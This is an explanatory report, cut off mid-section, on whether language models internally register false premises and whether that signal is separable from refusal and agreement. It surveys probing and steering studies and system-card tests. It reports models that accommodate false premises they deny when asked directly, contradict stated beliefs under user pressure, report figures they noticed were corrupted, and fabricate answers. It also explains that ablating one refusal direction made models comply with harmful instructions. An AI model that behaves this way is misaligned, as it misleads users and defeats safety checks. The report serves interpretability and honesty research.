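# Whether a language model's internal false-premise signal is separable from its refusal and compliance behaviour

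## False premises, internal signals and what separable means

A false premise is a false claim that a question or request takes for granted. For example, "When did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" assumes that he won the prize for relativity, but he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. A large language model may point this out, or it may simply give a year. Some researchers who study the inside of these models ask whether a model that gives a year still has an internal signal that the premise is false. They also ask whether that signal is separate from the processes that make the model correct users, refuse their requests or go along with them.

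Linguists call the assumed claim a presupposition, and people often accept presuppositions harmlessly. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) compares a speaker who has to take a dog to the vet with one who has to take a penguin. Listeners readily accept that the first speaker owns a dog, even if this is new to them, but are slower to accept that the second owns a penguin. Accepting a premise is therefore normal in conversation, but it becomes a fault when the premise is false and the listener is in a position to know it.

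*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) defines false premises more exactly, using facts written as triples of subject, predicate and object. A question has a false premise when it assumes a false triple. "How many eyes does the sun have?" has a false premise because it assumes the triple (sun, has property, eye). "Does the sun have eyes?" contains the same triple but does not assume it, so it is an ordinary question whose answer is no.

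### What a model can do with a false premise

This report distinguishes four responses to the Einstein question. A correction tells the user that the premise is false, whether or not it also helps with the rest. An accommodation proceeds as if the premise were true. "In 1921" is an accommodation, and because Einstein's prize was the one for 1921, the answer leaves the reader surer of the mistake. An abstention gives no answer, because the model has none or because none exists. "I don't know which year that was" is an abstention that doesn't challenge the premise. A refusal declines the request, usually because the model treats it as harmful. The Einstein question gives no cause for refusal, though a request can be both harmful and based on a false premise. Models can also make the opposite error, a false challenge, by contesting a premise that is true, for instance by telling someone who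 asks when Einstein won his Nobel Prize that he never won one.

Responses can't be sorted into these classes by "yes" or "no" alone. Sieker and colleagues asked models, in German, whether an audience had possibly applauded when the politician Janine Wissler stopped her magic show at the conference of the AfD, a rival party. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered that no, there was no evidence of applause. That answer still presupposes the false premise that there was a magic show. Seven annotators therefore sorted the responses by hand as accommodating, rejecting or imprecise. GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 84% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 2.4%. Llama-3-8B accommodated it in 50%, gave an imprecise answer in 34% and rejected it in under 16%. (The running text of the paper gives Llama a rejection rate of 50%, but the three shares add up to 100% only with the lower figure.)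 Counting every uncorrected premise as an accepted one would therefore misclassify the imprecise third of Llama's responses.

### Denying a claim and then accepting it

Some of these failures occur because the model lacks the relevant fact. Others are more puzzling because the model gets the fact right when asked directly. Hu and colleagues asked several large models of the time, "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" GPT-3 said they were bigger, Bloom said they were smaller, and Jurassic-1 said they were the same size. But when asked "Do tigers lay eggs?", GPT-3 and Bloom said no, and Jurassic-1 replied that tigers give birth to live young. A smaller model, MACAW, answered yes to both questions, so a missing fact is enough to explain its mistake. Hu and colleagues proposed that the larger models had the knowledge but that it was inactive, because questions with plainly false premises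 are rare in training text.

FalseQA is a dataset of 2,365 false-premise questions in eight categories of error, from impossible properties to events that never happened. Twenty annotators wrote the questions, explained what was wrong with each, and then made the smallest edit that would give it a true premise. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became "List a software that is developed by Bill Gates". The pairing makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising the style of trick questions. After further training on 256 of the false-premise questions, models with more than a billion parameters could tell the two kinds apart with over 70% accuracy. When some general questions were added to the training, one model identified 86.7% of the false-premise questions and wrongly rebutted only 1.4% of general ones. That so little training was enough suggests that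 the models already had most of what they needed, but it does not show that a model without this training has the relevant fact available when it answers a false-premise question.

The false premises in FalseQA are obvious to a human reader, unlike many of those in CREPE, whose questions people posted in earnest on Reddit. Hu and colleagues noted that the ChatGPT of the time already handled FalseQA's tricky questions well, so later tests have needed less obvious premises.

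Anthropic regularly tests models with both direct and indirect questions about false premises. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety and capability report released with the model in May, describes the design. The testers present each false premise directly ("Does X exist?") and in a question that assumes it ("How is X usually applied?"). The score, which Anthropic calls an honesty rate, is the share of premises that the model rejects both times. Anthropic counts it as dishonest when a model rejects a premise in the direct question but accepts it in the indirect one, on the grounds that the model is accepting something that conflicts with its internal knowledge.

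Published rates for recent models are around 80%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 80.0% for that model, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The only figure found for Claude Opus 4.7 is 77.2%, which is also second-hand and comes from the news report *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview, so its rate would be above 80% if Mythos Preview's score was the same in both models' cards. Anthropic made the test harder for the Mythos Preview card, so these rates can't be compared with scores from older cards, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.5.

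The remaining fifth is an upper bound on how often a model contradicts itself about a premise. It includes premises that the model denies directly but accepts indirectly, as well as premises that it accepts both times because it does not know they are false. The true rate of contradiction could therefore be much lower.

Anthropic also runs a version on science and mathematics problems. The user proposes a wrong answer, either neutrally or with some pressure to agree, and the score is how often the model still reaches the right one. Opus 4.8 did better than earlier Opus and Sonnet models and worse than Mythos Preview. Because the user states the wrong answer openly, whereas a false premise is usually mentioned without drawing attention to it, this variant is closer to a test of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's stated view but gives a different answer when the user expresses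 no view.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, still has a section on false premises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from the end of June, does not, and neither do the July card for Claude Opus 5 and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All four cards keep a related test called MASK, which elicits a model's belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure from a user or from the developer's instructions. On 904 prompts, Sonnet 5 contradicted itself 3.1% of the time, Mythos 5 8.6% and the older Sonnet 4.6 13.3%. Mythos 5 contradicted itself more often than Sonnet 5 despite being much more capable, so general ability does not determine how often a model contradicts its stated beliefs.

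Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't either. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models that can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and turned each into five queries: a neutral question, one that expresses a tentative belief in the claim, one that assumes evidence for it exists, a request for an article supporting it, and a demand for such an article with citations. Another language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim. The table gives the share of responses that disagreed with false claims and agreed with true ones, averaged over the five kinds of query.

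| Model | False claims, reasoning off | False claims, reasoning on | True claims, reasoning off | True claims, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

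Reasoning "off" means the minimal setting for GPT-5 Mini, and "on" means medium for both GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS. With reasoning on, the models still left 26 to 42% of false claims unchallenged, and 37 to 70% when the user demanded an article with citations. Some of these failures again reflect ignorance, since the average includes neutral questions that contain no assumptions. The two Qwen models also became less accurate on true claims. A model that simply disagreed more often would produce the same pattern, which is one reason to report challenges to true claims alongside corrections of false ones. Sathyanathan and colleagues ran these tests in December 2025 on models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the rates are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

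They also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning before agreeing with the user. Anthropic reports a similar pattern from a test in which Claude analyses data with a few corrupted entries. When Claude failed, it usually noticed the questionable handling of those entries but reported the resulting numbers anyway, although Opus 4.8 never did so.

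Written reasoning is still output, however, and a model may register things that it never writes down. A correct answer to a direct question is also limited evidence that the model notices the error in an indirect one, because the direct question asks it to judge the claim. When the question asks for something else, the model may never recall the fact. Behaviour alone is consistent with at least three accounts. The model may recognise the false premise but fail to act on it, the components that recognise the error may also govern agreement with the user, or the model may have no stable recognition of the error. Work on "false premise heads", parts of a model that disrupt its recall of the fact, is relevant to the third account. Deciding between these accounts requires examining the model's internals.

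### Reading a signal and changing it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. The vector is a list of numbers, around 4,000 of them in a mid-sized open model. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output back to it, so the vector at layer 20 contains the contributions of all earlier layers. A false-premise signal is information in these vectors that distinguishes false-premise prompts from true-premise ones. The term does not imply that the model believes or is aware of anything.

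The simplest tool for finding such a signal is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from prompts they have labelled as having a false premise or not. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results; a high total means "false premise". The researchers then test it on new prompts. If it classifies these correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This does not show whether the model uses that information.

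Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false-premise prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen true-premise prompt, with ties counting half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.0. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic used AUROC to measure how well internal signals of "evaluation awareness" separated test conversations from real ones. Real transcripts written by a different model scored higher for evaluation awareness than real transcripts of Sonnet 5's own sessions, so the probe was evidently responding to something besides testing. Anthropic cautions that probes may encode spurious concepts.

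Anthropic had built those probes from a difference in activations between contrasting prompts, which is also a common way to look for a false-premise signal. Average the activations over the false-premise prompts, average them over the true-premise prompts, and subtract:

d = mean(h | false premise) − mean(h | true premise)

Here h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token, and d is the difference-of-means direction. d is a recognition direction when it separates faulty prompts from sound ones. The term also covers directions for impossible or unanswerable questions.

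Researchers compare two directions, d and r, using the cosine of the angle between them, cos(d, r) = (d · r) / (|d| |r|). It is 1 when the directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too small to show that the two directions are the same.

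Reading the activations can show that a signal is present. To find out whether the signal has any effect, researchers change it while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction d to the activations h, giving h + a·d, where a sets the strength. Ablation removes the direction by subtracting the projection of h on d, giving h − (h · u)u, where u is d scaled to length one. For example, if the residual stream had only two entries, with h = (3, 4) and d = (2, 0), steering with a = 1.5 would give (6, 4) and ablation would give (0, 4). Both leave the second entry unchanged because the second entry of d is zero.

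Both operations are harder to interpret on a real model. Strong steering can push activations into a range the model never produces by itself. Its responses may then change only because it is malfunctioning, so a careful experiment also steers with random vectors of the same length. Ablation leaves intact any copies of the same information along other directions, so a response that persists after ablation may have come from one of those copies.

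### The refusal direction

The best-known use of these methods concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) ran harmful and harmless instructions through a chat model and took the difference of means at each layer and at several token positions near the end of the prompt. They then chose the candidate direction that worked best on separate test prompts. They repeated this for thirteen open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

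In each model, ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token largely stopped refusals, and the model complied with harmful instructions. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests as well. Many people were surprised that one direction out of thousands controlled so much of a safety behaviour, and the refusal direction became the standard comparison for any other signal that might influence whether a model complies.

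The direction came from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts in chat models that refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones. The two sets of prompts therefore differed both in content and in what the model was about to do, so the direction could reflect a judgement that the request is harmful, the decision to decline, or some of each. It also has no stated connection with false premises. Correcting a user about Einstein and declining to help with a bomb may use different mechanisms, even though both go against what the user wanted.

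### Four meanings of separable

Researchers who call a signal separable from behaviour may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

The weakest claim is that the signal is readable when behaviour is held fixed. An invented example shows why this needs checking. Suppose a model corrects 60 of 100 false-premise prompts and wrongly challenges 5 of 100 true-premise prompts. A detector reads only the model's coming response, scoring 1 if the model is about to challenge the premise and 0 otherwise. If we pick one prompt of each kind at random, the false-premise prompt scores higher with probability 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, and the two tie with probability 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.41. The AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.57 + 0.205 = 0.775, which equals (0.60 + 0.95)/2. In a paper, that figure could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model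 recognises false premises.

Comparing prompts that drew the same behaviour from the model shows that the detector tracks only whether the model challenged the prompt. It scores all 65 challenged prompts as 1 and the other 135 as 0, so its AUROC for false premises is 0.5 within each group. A detector with information about the premise beyond the model's behaviour would do better than 0.5. The unchallenged group is the better test of this because it contains 40 false-premise prompts that the model accommodated and 95 true-premise prompts that it answered normally, whereas the challenged group contains only five true-premise prompts.

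The same imbalance affects difference-of-means directions. Suppose the activations gain a vector p when the premise is false and a vector c when the model is about to challenge the premise. The average activations contain p + 0.60c for false-premise prompts and 0.05c for true-premise prompts, so the difference is d = p + 0.55c. Even if p were zero, a researcher would still find a direction, and steering with it would plausibly make the model challenge more premises. Computing the difference only among prompts with the same response removes c and leaves p.

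Holding the response fixed does not fully control for behaviour, because a model can be close to correcting a user and still not do it. Suppose that, over many attempts, a model would challenge each false premise 60% of the time and each true one 5% of the time. On a single attempt it would go along with some of the false premises, and a detector that reads its inclination to challenge would still distinguish these perfectly from the true ones. The detector would be tracking whether the premise is false only through that inclination. Matching prompts on how often the model challenges them over repeated attempts is a stricter control than matching them on one response.

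A second claim is that the signal has a different direction from, for instance, refusal. The usual evidence is a low cosine between the two directions, but the invented example shows how much the cosine can depend on the choice of prompts. Suppose p and c have equal length and are at right angles, so they are as distinct as two directions can be. The cosine between d and c is still 0.55/√(1 + 0.55²), or about 0.48. A researcher could take that for substantial overlap, when all of it comes from the model having corrected more prompts in one set than it challenged in the other. Even a cosine of zero would not rule out that two signals are successive steps in one process, because a later layer can read one direction and write to another.

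Independent change is a stronger claim. It requires that the signal can change without the behaviour changing, and that the behaviour can change without the signal changing. Steering and ablation test the first condition. To test the second, it can be enough to instruct the model not to correct the user and see whether the signal persists. It may well be that only one condition holds. For example, the signal might persist when the model is told not to correct the user, while removing the signal might stop the corrections. Researchers would disagree about whether such a signal is separable, so it is better to report the results for both conditions than a single verdict. A signal that could change freely without affecting any response would fully meet the first condition, but strengthening it would not reduce accommodation.

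The fourth claim is that the signal survives training that changes behaviour. Developers keep adjusting their models after the initial training, which can make a model more agreeable or more ready to object. Such changes may take little data, since a few hundred examples were enough to teach models to pick out false premises in the FalseQA experiments. To test the claim, a researcher measures the signal before and after such training. If the same probe still works afterwards, the model still represents the signal in the same place and in the same way. If only a newly trained probe works, the information is still in the model but may have moved, and anyone monitoring it with the old probe would have lost track of it without knowing.

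## The case that models recognise the fault but do not act on it

In a routing failure, a model represents internally that a premise is false before it writes anything, but still answers as if the premise were true. The failure lies between that representation and whatever decides the response. This differs from an encoding failure, in which the model never represents the fault. The best evidence for routing failures comes from impossible questions and questions about invented things, and much less of it concerns ordinary false premises.

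Reasoning models sometimes write that a problem might lack information but still fail to abstain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open reasoning models maths problems with no solution, such as ones missing a key number. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so on only 17 to 54% of the problems. In some failures, the model invented the missing detail. In others, it reasoned in circles until it ran out of tokens, while noting that the problem might lack information. When the researchers interrupted the models in these circling cases and asked for an answer at once, the models correctly abstained more than half the time.

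Liu and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations from the model's reasoning. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most of them distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. But by then the model may already have written that something is missing, and a probe could be detecting that statement. To show that the model has the information from the start, researchers have to probe activations from before the first token of the response.

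### Impossible questions in maths and code

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) uses questions that break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may say it is 0. The Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` raises an error because numbers have no such method, but a model may say it returns `True`.

The experiments used 800 pairs of maths prompts in 16 categories and 800 pairs of code prompts in eight. Both prompts in a pair concern the same operation, but only one has an answer. For example, 84 ÷ 0 is paired with a division by a nonzero number. The answerable and unanswerable prompts were so similar in length that length alone distinguished them no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

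For each prompt, Du and Hu took the residual stream at the last token, at one layer per model. These activations differ for many reasons besides the fault, such as topic and phrasing. To remove such differences, they found the 100 directions along which the answerable prompts vary most and subtracted the part of each activation that lies along them. If the rows of a matrix V are these 100 directions, the remainder is

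r = h − VᵀVh

and the recognition direction is the difference of means between the remainders:

d = mean(r | impossible) − mean(r | answerable)

A new prompt's score is the cosine between its remainder and d. Half of the prompts were used to compute d and the other half to test it, and the reported figures are averages over five such splits.

The test covered eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, each on both datasets. Across the 22 combinations, the mean AUROC was 0.939, ranging from 0.841 for SmolLM2-1.7B on code to 0.993 for Qwen3-32B on maths. Without the projection, the mean was still 0.907. Difficulty does not explain the result, because a recognition direction that scored 0.96 at separating impossible from answerable prompts scored only 0.61 at separating hard answerable prompts from easy ones.

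The scores are also higher than a detector could reach by reading only the model's coming response. On maths, Mistral-7B acknowledged the fault in 29 of 50 impossible prompts. Even if the model never wrongly called an answerable prompt impossible, a detector based on its responses would score (0.58 + 1)/2 = 0.79, whereas the recognition direction scored 0.909. The activations therefore contain information that the response does not, but this could still be a graded inclination to object, as in the invented example of a model that challenges each false premise 60% of the time. Du and Hu did not report how well the direction works on the impossible prompts that models answered anyway, the most important comparison for a routing failure.

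The average also hides large differences between kinds of fault. In an earlier run with eight models, the direction picked out square roots of negative numbers with an AUROC of at least 0.999 in every model. For inverses of singular matrices, which do not exist, it scored 0.55 in Mistral-7B and 0.96 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A minus sign under a root is visible in the prompt, but recognising a singular matrix requires working out its determinant. Du and Hu's two opening examples also come from categories with weaker scores, undefined trigonometric values (0.67 to 0.87) and calls to methods that do not exist (0.63 to 0.89). When a model says that the cotangent of −540° is 0, it may well have failed to recognise the fault.

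### The angle between recognition and refusal

Du and Hu argue that models answer impossible questions because refusal works along a different direction from recognition. Following Arditi and colleagues, they computed a refusal direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and a behavioural check confirmed it in 20 of the 22 combinations. The cosine between the refusal and recognition directions averaged 0.087 and ranged from 0.020 to 0.130, so the two are nearly at right angles.

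Refusal may be the wrong behaviour to examine, though, because a good reply about the cotangent says that the value is undefined without declining to help. None of the 50 impossible prompts drew an outright refusal in the eight combinations where Du and Hu examined the responses. They therefore computed another direction from the impossible prompts alone, by subtracting the average activation before responses that gave an answer from the average before responses that acknowledged the fault. In the six combinations with the better-checked labels, the cosine between this behaviour direction and the recognition direction averaged 0.40 (range 0.16 to 0.59). Its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.08.

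So the recognition direction overlaps more with the model's own way of pointing out a fault than with refusal. Even this overlap could come from how the recognition direction was made. The models acknowledged the fault in about 48% of the impossible prompts and presumably in very few of the answerable ones. In the earlier example, where the vectors p for the fault and c for the inclination to object are equally long, a 48% share would make the difference of means p + 0.48c, whose cosine with c is about 0.43. The observed value is 0.40. The real lengths of p and c are unknown, so the match may be a coincidence, but an overlap of this size is not evidence that recognition influences the response.

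The low cosine with refusal also depends on the projection. With full activations, Du and Hu found that the cosine averaged 0.240 and reached 0.781 for Gemma-3-4B on code. They traced an average of 81% of this overlap to the 100 removed directions, which they interpret as topic, format and sentence structure. But those directions alone separate impossible from answerable prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.890. If this separation comes from wording, the paired prompts are not matched closely enough in wording, which may have inflated the main result too. Alternatively, the directions may encode part of the model's recognition of the fault, in which case the projection removed the part of the signal that overlaps most with refusal.

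The latter possibility has some support. The refusal direction, which Du and Hu computed without any maths prompts, separated impossible from answerable maths problems with a mean AUROC of 0.834, ranging from 0.600 to 0.962 across models. A mechanism that works along this direction would therefore receive some information about impossible problems, although Du and Hu again attribute the separation to shared wording and format.

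Cosines from full activations also have problems. For Gemma-3-4B on maths, the cosine between recognition and the behaviour direction was −0.23 in full activations, with a confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.60, and 0.49 after the projection. Du and Hu have a reasonable case for preferring the projected figures, but readers who see only 0.087 cannot tell how much the result depends on that choice.

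### Steering along the recognition direction

Steering is a more direct test, because a change in the response means that the direction affects later computation in the model. Du and Hu steered four models. They added d on normal questions to see whether the model would start calling them impossible. They also subtracted d on impossible questions whose fault the model had acknowledged, to see whether it would start answering them. They counted the responses that changed and deducted the number that changed under a random direction of the same strength. The table gives the net change in percentage points at the best of four strengths.

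| Model | Maths, d added | Maths, d subtracted | Code, d added | Code, d subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Every net effect is positive, but only Mistral-7B shifted by more than 30 points in all four tests. The other models often began producing repetition or nonsense before their behaviour changed. At the second-highest strength, this affected 31 to 46% of their steered outputs, compared with under 10% for Mistral-7B. Some of the groups were also small. Gemma-3-4B acknowledged the fault in only 15 of the impossible code prompts, so its 40-point effect amounts to six prompts. All the figures are also biased upwards because each uses the best of four strengths, chosen after the tests.

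The labels are another weakness. Du and Hu classified the responses using a language model that followed a written rubric, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases. A second check of one set of Mistral-7B's code responses overturned 10 of 37 apparent changes, though the best effect for that test stayed at 35 points. An earlier keyword-based scoring method had put the strong effects at 42 to 100 points, compared with 33 to 52 under the newer method. The keyword method had counted normal answers followed by an irrelevant warning, as well as some gibberish that contained the right words. The effects survived the stricter scoring, but their size depends on who or what labels the responses.

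A weak connection, in which recognition influences the response but the tendency to answer often outweighs it, fits these results better than a strict routing failure. If the signal never reached the response, adding d would do nothing, and the models would not have acknowledged about half of the impossible prompts without steering. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that when they interrupted models, those that went on to fail were less confident in "I don't know" than those that went on to abstain correctly.

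It is less clear that recognition itself produced the steering effects. If d partly represents the model's tendency to object, as the 48% calculation suggests it might, adding d also pushes the model directly towards objecting. Computing d only from prompts that the model answered would reduce this problem.

Du and Hu also asked whether instruction tuning had separated recognition from refusal. They compared six instruction-tuned models with base models, which have had only the initial training on text. In the base models, the recognition direction already separated the maths prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.977. The cosine between the recognition and refusal directions was on average 0.037 higher after instruction tuning, with individual changes from −0.008 to 0.110. Both the signal and its near-right angle to refusal therefore seem to come mostly from the initial training. In Qwen3-8B, however,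 the cosine rose from about zero to 0.11, so that model's small overlap arose during instruction tuning. Du and Hu computed a new recognition direction for each model, so they showed that the information is present before and after tuning, but not that one probe would work on both.

### Invented countries and treaties

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied a fault closer to a false premise, using questions about invented things. "What is the capital of Norlandia?", for example, assumes that Norlandia exists. Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, made up an answer to about 70% of these questions. Yet from the fifth of its 26 layers onwards, a linear probe separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000.

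The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the names were obviously invented. The length of the vector that represents a name before the first layer was enough to classify 83% of them correctly. One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, also separated obscure real entities from famous ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The signal therefore seems to track how familiar a name is. Nauru may be unfamiliar to a model without being represented as fictional, and a model very familiar with Einstein may still get his prize wrong.

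Using detection to improve answers was harder. The difference-of-means direction also detected invented entities perfectly, but adding it made the model fabricate more. Galeone and colleagues had more success with a direction taken from the model's output weights. These weights contain a vector for each word or piece of a word, and the model is more likely to output those whose vectors best match its final residual stream. They averaged the vectors of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". Adding the resulting direction cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% and caused no refusals on 50 real questions.

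Galeone and colleagues regard this as only a partial success, although a 30-point drop is close to what Du and Hu count as causal control. The drop may also have little to do with recognition. A direction made from the vector for "Unfortunately" makes that word more likely whether or not the model has recognised a fault, and a response that opens with "Unfortunately" is unlikely to name a capital.

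They built a refusal direction in the same way, by subtracting words such as "Yes" from words such as "cannot", whereas Arditi and colleagues had used activations. Its cosine similarity with the cautious-word direction was 0.12 in Gemma 2-2B-it and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. Its cosine similarity with the difference-of-means direction was −0.06.

Much of the 0.12 may come from the word lists. Each direction is the average of some favoured words minus the average of some disfavoured ones. The cautious-word direction uses five of each and the refusal direction four of each. "I" is favoured in both, "The" is disfavoured in both, and "It" is favoured in one and disfavoured in the other. If all the word vectors were equally long and at right angles to each other, each shared word would contribute 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, and the cosine would be

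(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) ≈ 0.11

Real word vectors do not meet these conditions, so this is only a rough estimate. But it offers an ordinary explanation for a figure that Galeone and colleagues describe as an invariant across models. It would also help explain why the cosine was 0.1197 in the base model and 0.1200 after instruction tuning. Both directions come entirely from the output weights, so that comparison shows only that the weights for these words hardly changed relative to each other, not how either model uses its recognition of an invented name.

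Galeone and colleagues then tilted the cautious-word direction 15° towards refusal and tested it on harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. They did not test the untilted direction on the same questions, so the tilt may have added nothing. In a smaller trial with questions about 20 invented entities, the model refused 17 with the untilted direction and 18 with the tilted one.

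The paper suggests that the model fabricates because it has a habit of copying names. Near the last layer, the model gave about 99% probability to starting its answer with "Nor", the first piece of "Norlandia", and removing the detection signal there hardly changed this. However, other content outweighs the detection signal even more when the question is about a real place, so this imbalance alone can't explain why the model gets invented places wrong.

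### What a low cosine does and does not show

The low cosine that both studies found between recognition and refusal does not establish that recognition can't affect the response. Galeone and colleagues warn against a closely related inference, that the cosine predicts whether a behaviour can be steered. In their tests, Gemma 2-2B-it always put code-block markers around JSON data, and adding a direction from the output weights stopped it every time. Yet that direction was almost at right angles to a detection direction computed from activations with and without the markers. The cosine was thus close to chance both for a behaviour they could control and for one they mostly couldn't.

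Llama 3.2-1B is an even clearer counterexample. Its cosine was 0.20, in the same low range as the other models, but it refused every question about invented entities and still answered those about real ones. Galeone and colleagues infer that detecting and acting are separate processes and that Llama's refusals follow some other path. A simpler conclusion is that detection can lead to refusal even when the cosine is low, so Gemma's low cosine does not show that the connection is broken there.

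One reason is that later layers can convert one direction into another. If a fault lies along a direction u and refusal along v, both of length one and at right angles, a later layer could compute

h′ = h + (h · u)v

which measures how strongly the fault is present and adds that amount to refusal. The signal then reaches the response in full. Some conversion of this kind is to be expected, since a model that recognises a fault halfway through its layers still has to turn it into words at the end.

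In real models, refusal directions at right angles can still affect each other. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found pairs of refusal directions at exact right angles. When they removed one of each pair, the other became weaker in later layers. A proof in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) also shows that two signals at right angles can be statistically related. For example, if activations lie on the surface of a sphere, a large value along one axis forces the values along all the others to be small.

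A low cosine can also arise because the direction that best detects something is rarely the one that best changes it. Suppose the means of faulty and sound prompts differ by 10 on one coordinate and by 1 on another, so the difference of means is (10, 1). Within each group, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, so the groups overlap heavily on it. The second has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it separates them almost perfectly. If the coordinates vary independently within each group, the best linear detector divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (10/100, 1/0.01) = (0.1, 100). The cosine between the two directions is about 0.10, although both describe the same difference between the groups.

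Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They limited how much each direction could disturb the model on unrelated text, so that no direction could do better merely by being applied more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. Du and Hu's projection has an effect similar to dividing by the variance, because it discards the directions in which answerable prompts vary most. Some of the angle Du and Hu measured may therefore come from choosing a direction that detects well. However, steering with the plain difference of means made Gemma 2-2B-it fabricate more, so it is not always the better choice.

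Two directions with a low cosine can still be related. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2-2B-it, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so 0.12 is about six times the usual value. Du and Hu's cosines are 2 to 13 times as large as those for random directions. These overlaps are probably not due to chance, but they could come from a shared mechanism, shared phrasing or, in the case of 0.12, three shared words. The cosines do show that recognition and refusal are different directions.

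Galeone and colleagues suggest the better question of whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects the condition that should trigger it. It did for the code-block markers, with an AUROC of about 1. Their refusal direction scored about 0.7 on invented entities, and Du and Hu's scored 0.834 on impossible maths. Both scores are well above chance but well below those of the dedicated detectors. These results are compatible with a weak connection between recognition and refusal, but do not establish one.

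### From impossible questions to false premises

Du and Hu tested whether the recognition direction from the maths prompts could also separate the false-premise questions in FalseQA from their corrected versions. They did not try to change how models respond to false premises. Across eight models, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. The higher scores suggest that some models represent impossible sums and false premises in partly similar ways. The lowest score is only a little better than guessing, though a model with that score might still represent false premises along another direction that can't be found using the maths prompts.

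Other evidence also suggests that the kind of fault matters. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that signals of unanswerability transfer well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason. In Du and Hu's tests on passages that may or may not contain the answer to a question, adding a recognition direction made models treat answerable questions as unanswerable in only 4 to 24% more cases than adding a random direction did. A direction chosen for its effect on behaviour can do better. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that steering with such a direction makes models abstain.

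A model can often detect an impossible sum from the prompt alone and an invented country from its unfamiliar name. The question "When did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" contains neither kind of clue, because Einstein, the prize and the theory are all real and famous. The model can detect the conflict only if it recalls what his prize was for. Otherwise, it has no false-premise signal to act on.

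## The case that the same components recognise the error and govern agreement

Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that one small set of attention heads contributes to both recognition and response, whereas the routing account places them in different parts of the model. The evidence comes from cases where a user states a falsehood and asks the model to confirm it, so it concerns sycophancy directly and false premises only indirectly. Pandey accepts that models register the error and even calls sycophancy a routing failure. But if the heads that register the error also restrain agreement, changing the signal will change the behaviour too.

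### Finding the shared heads

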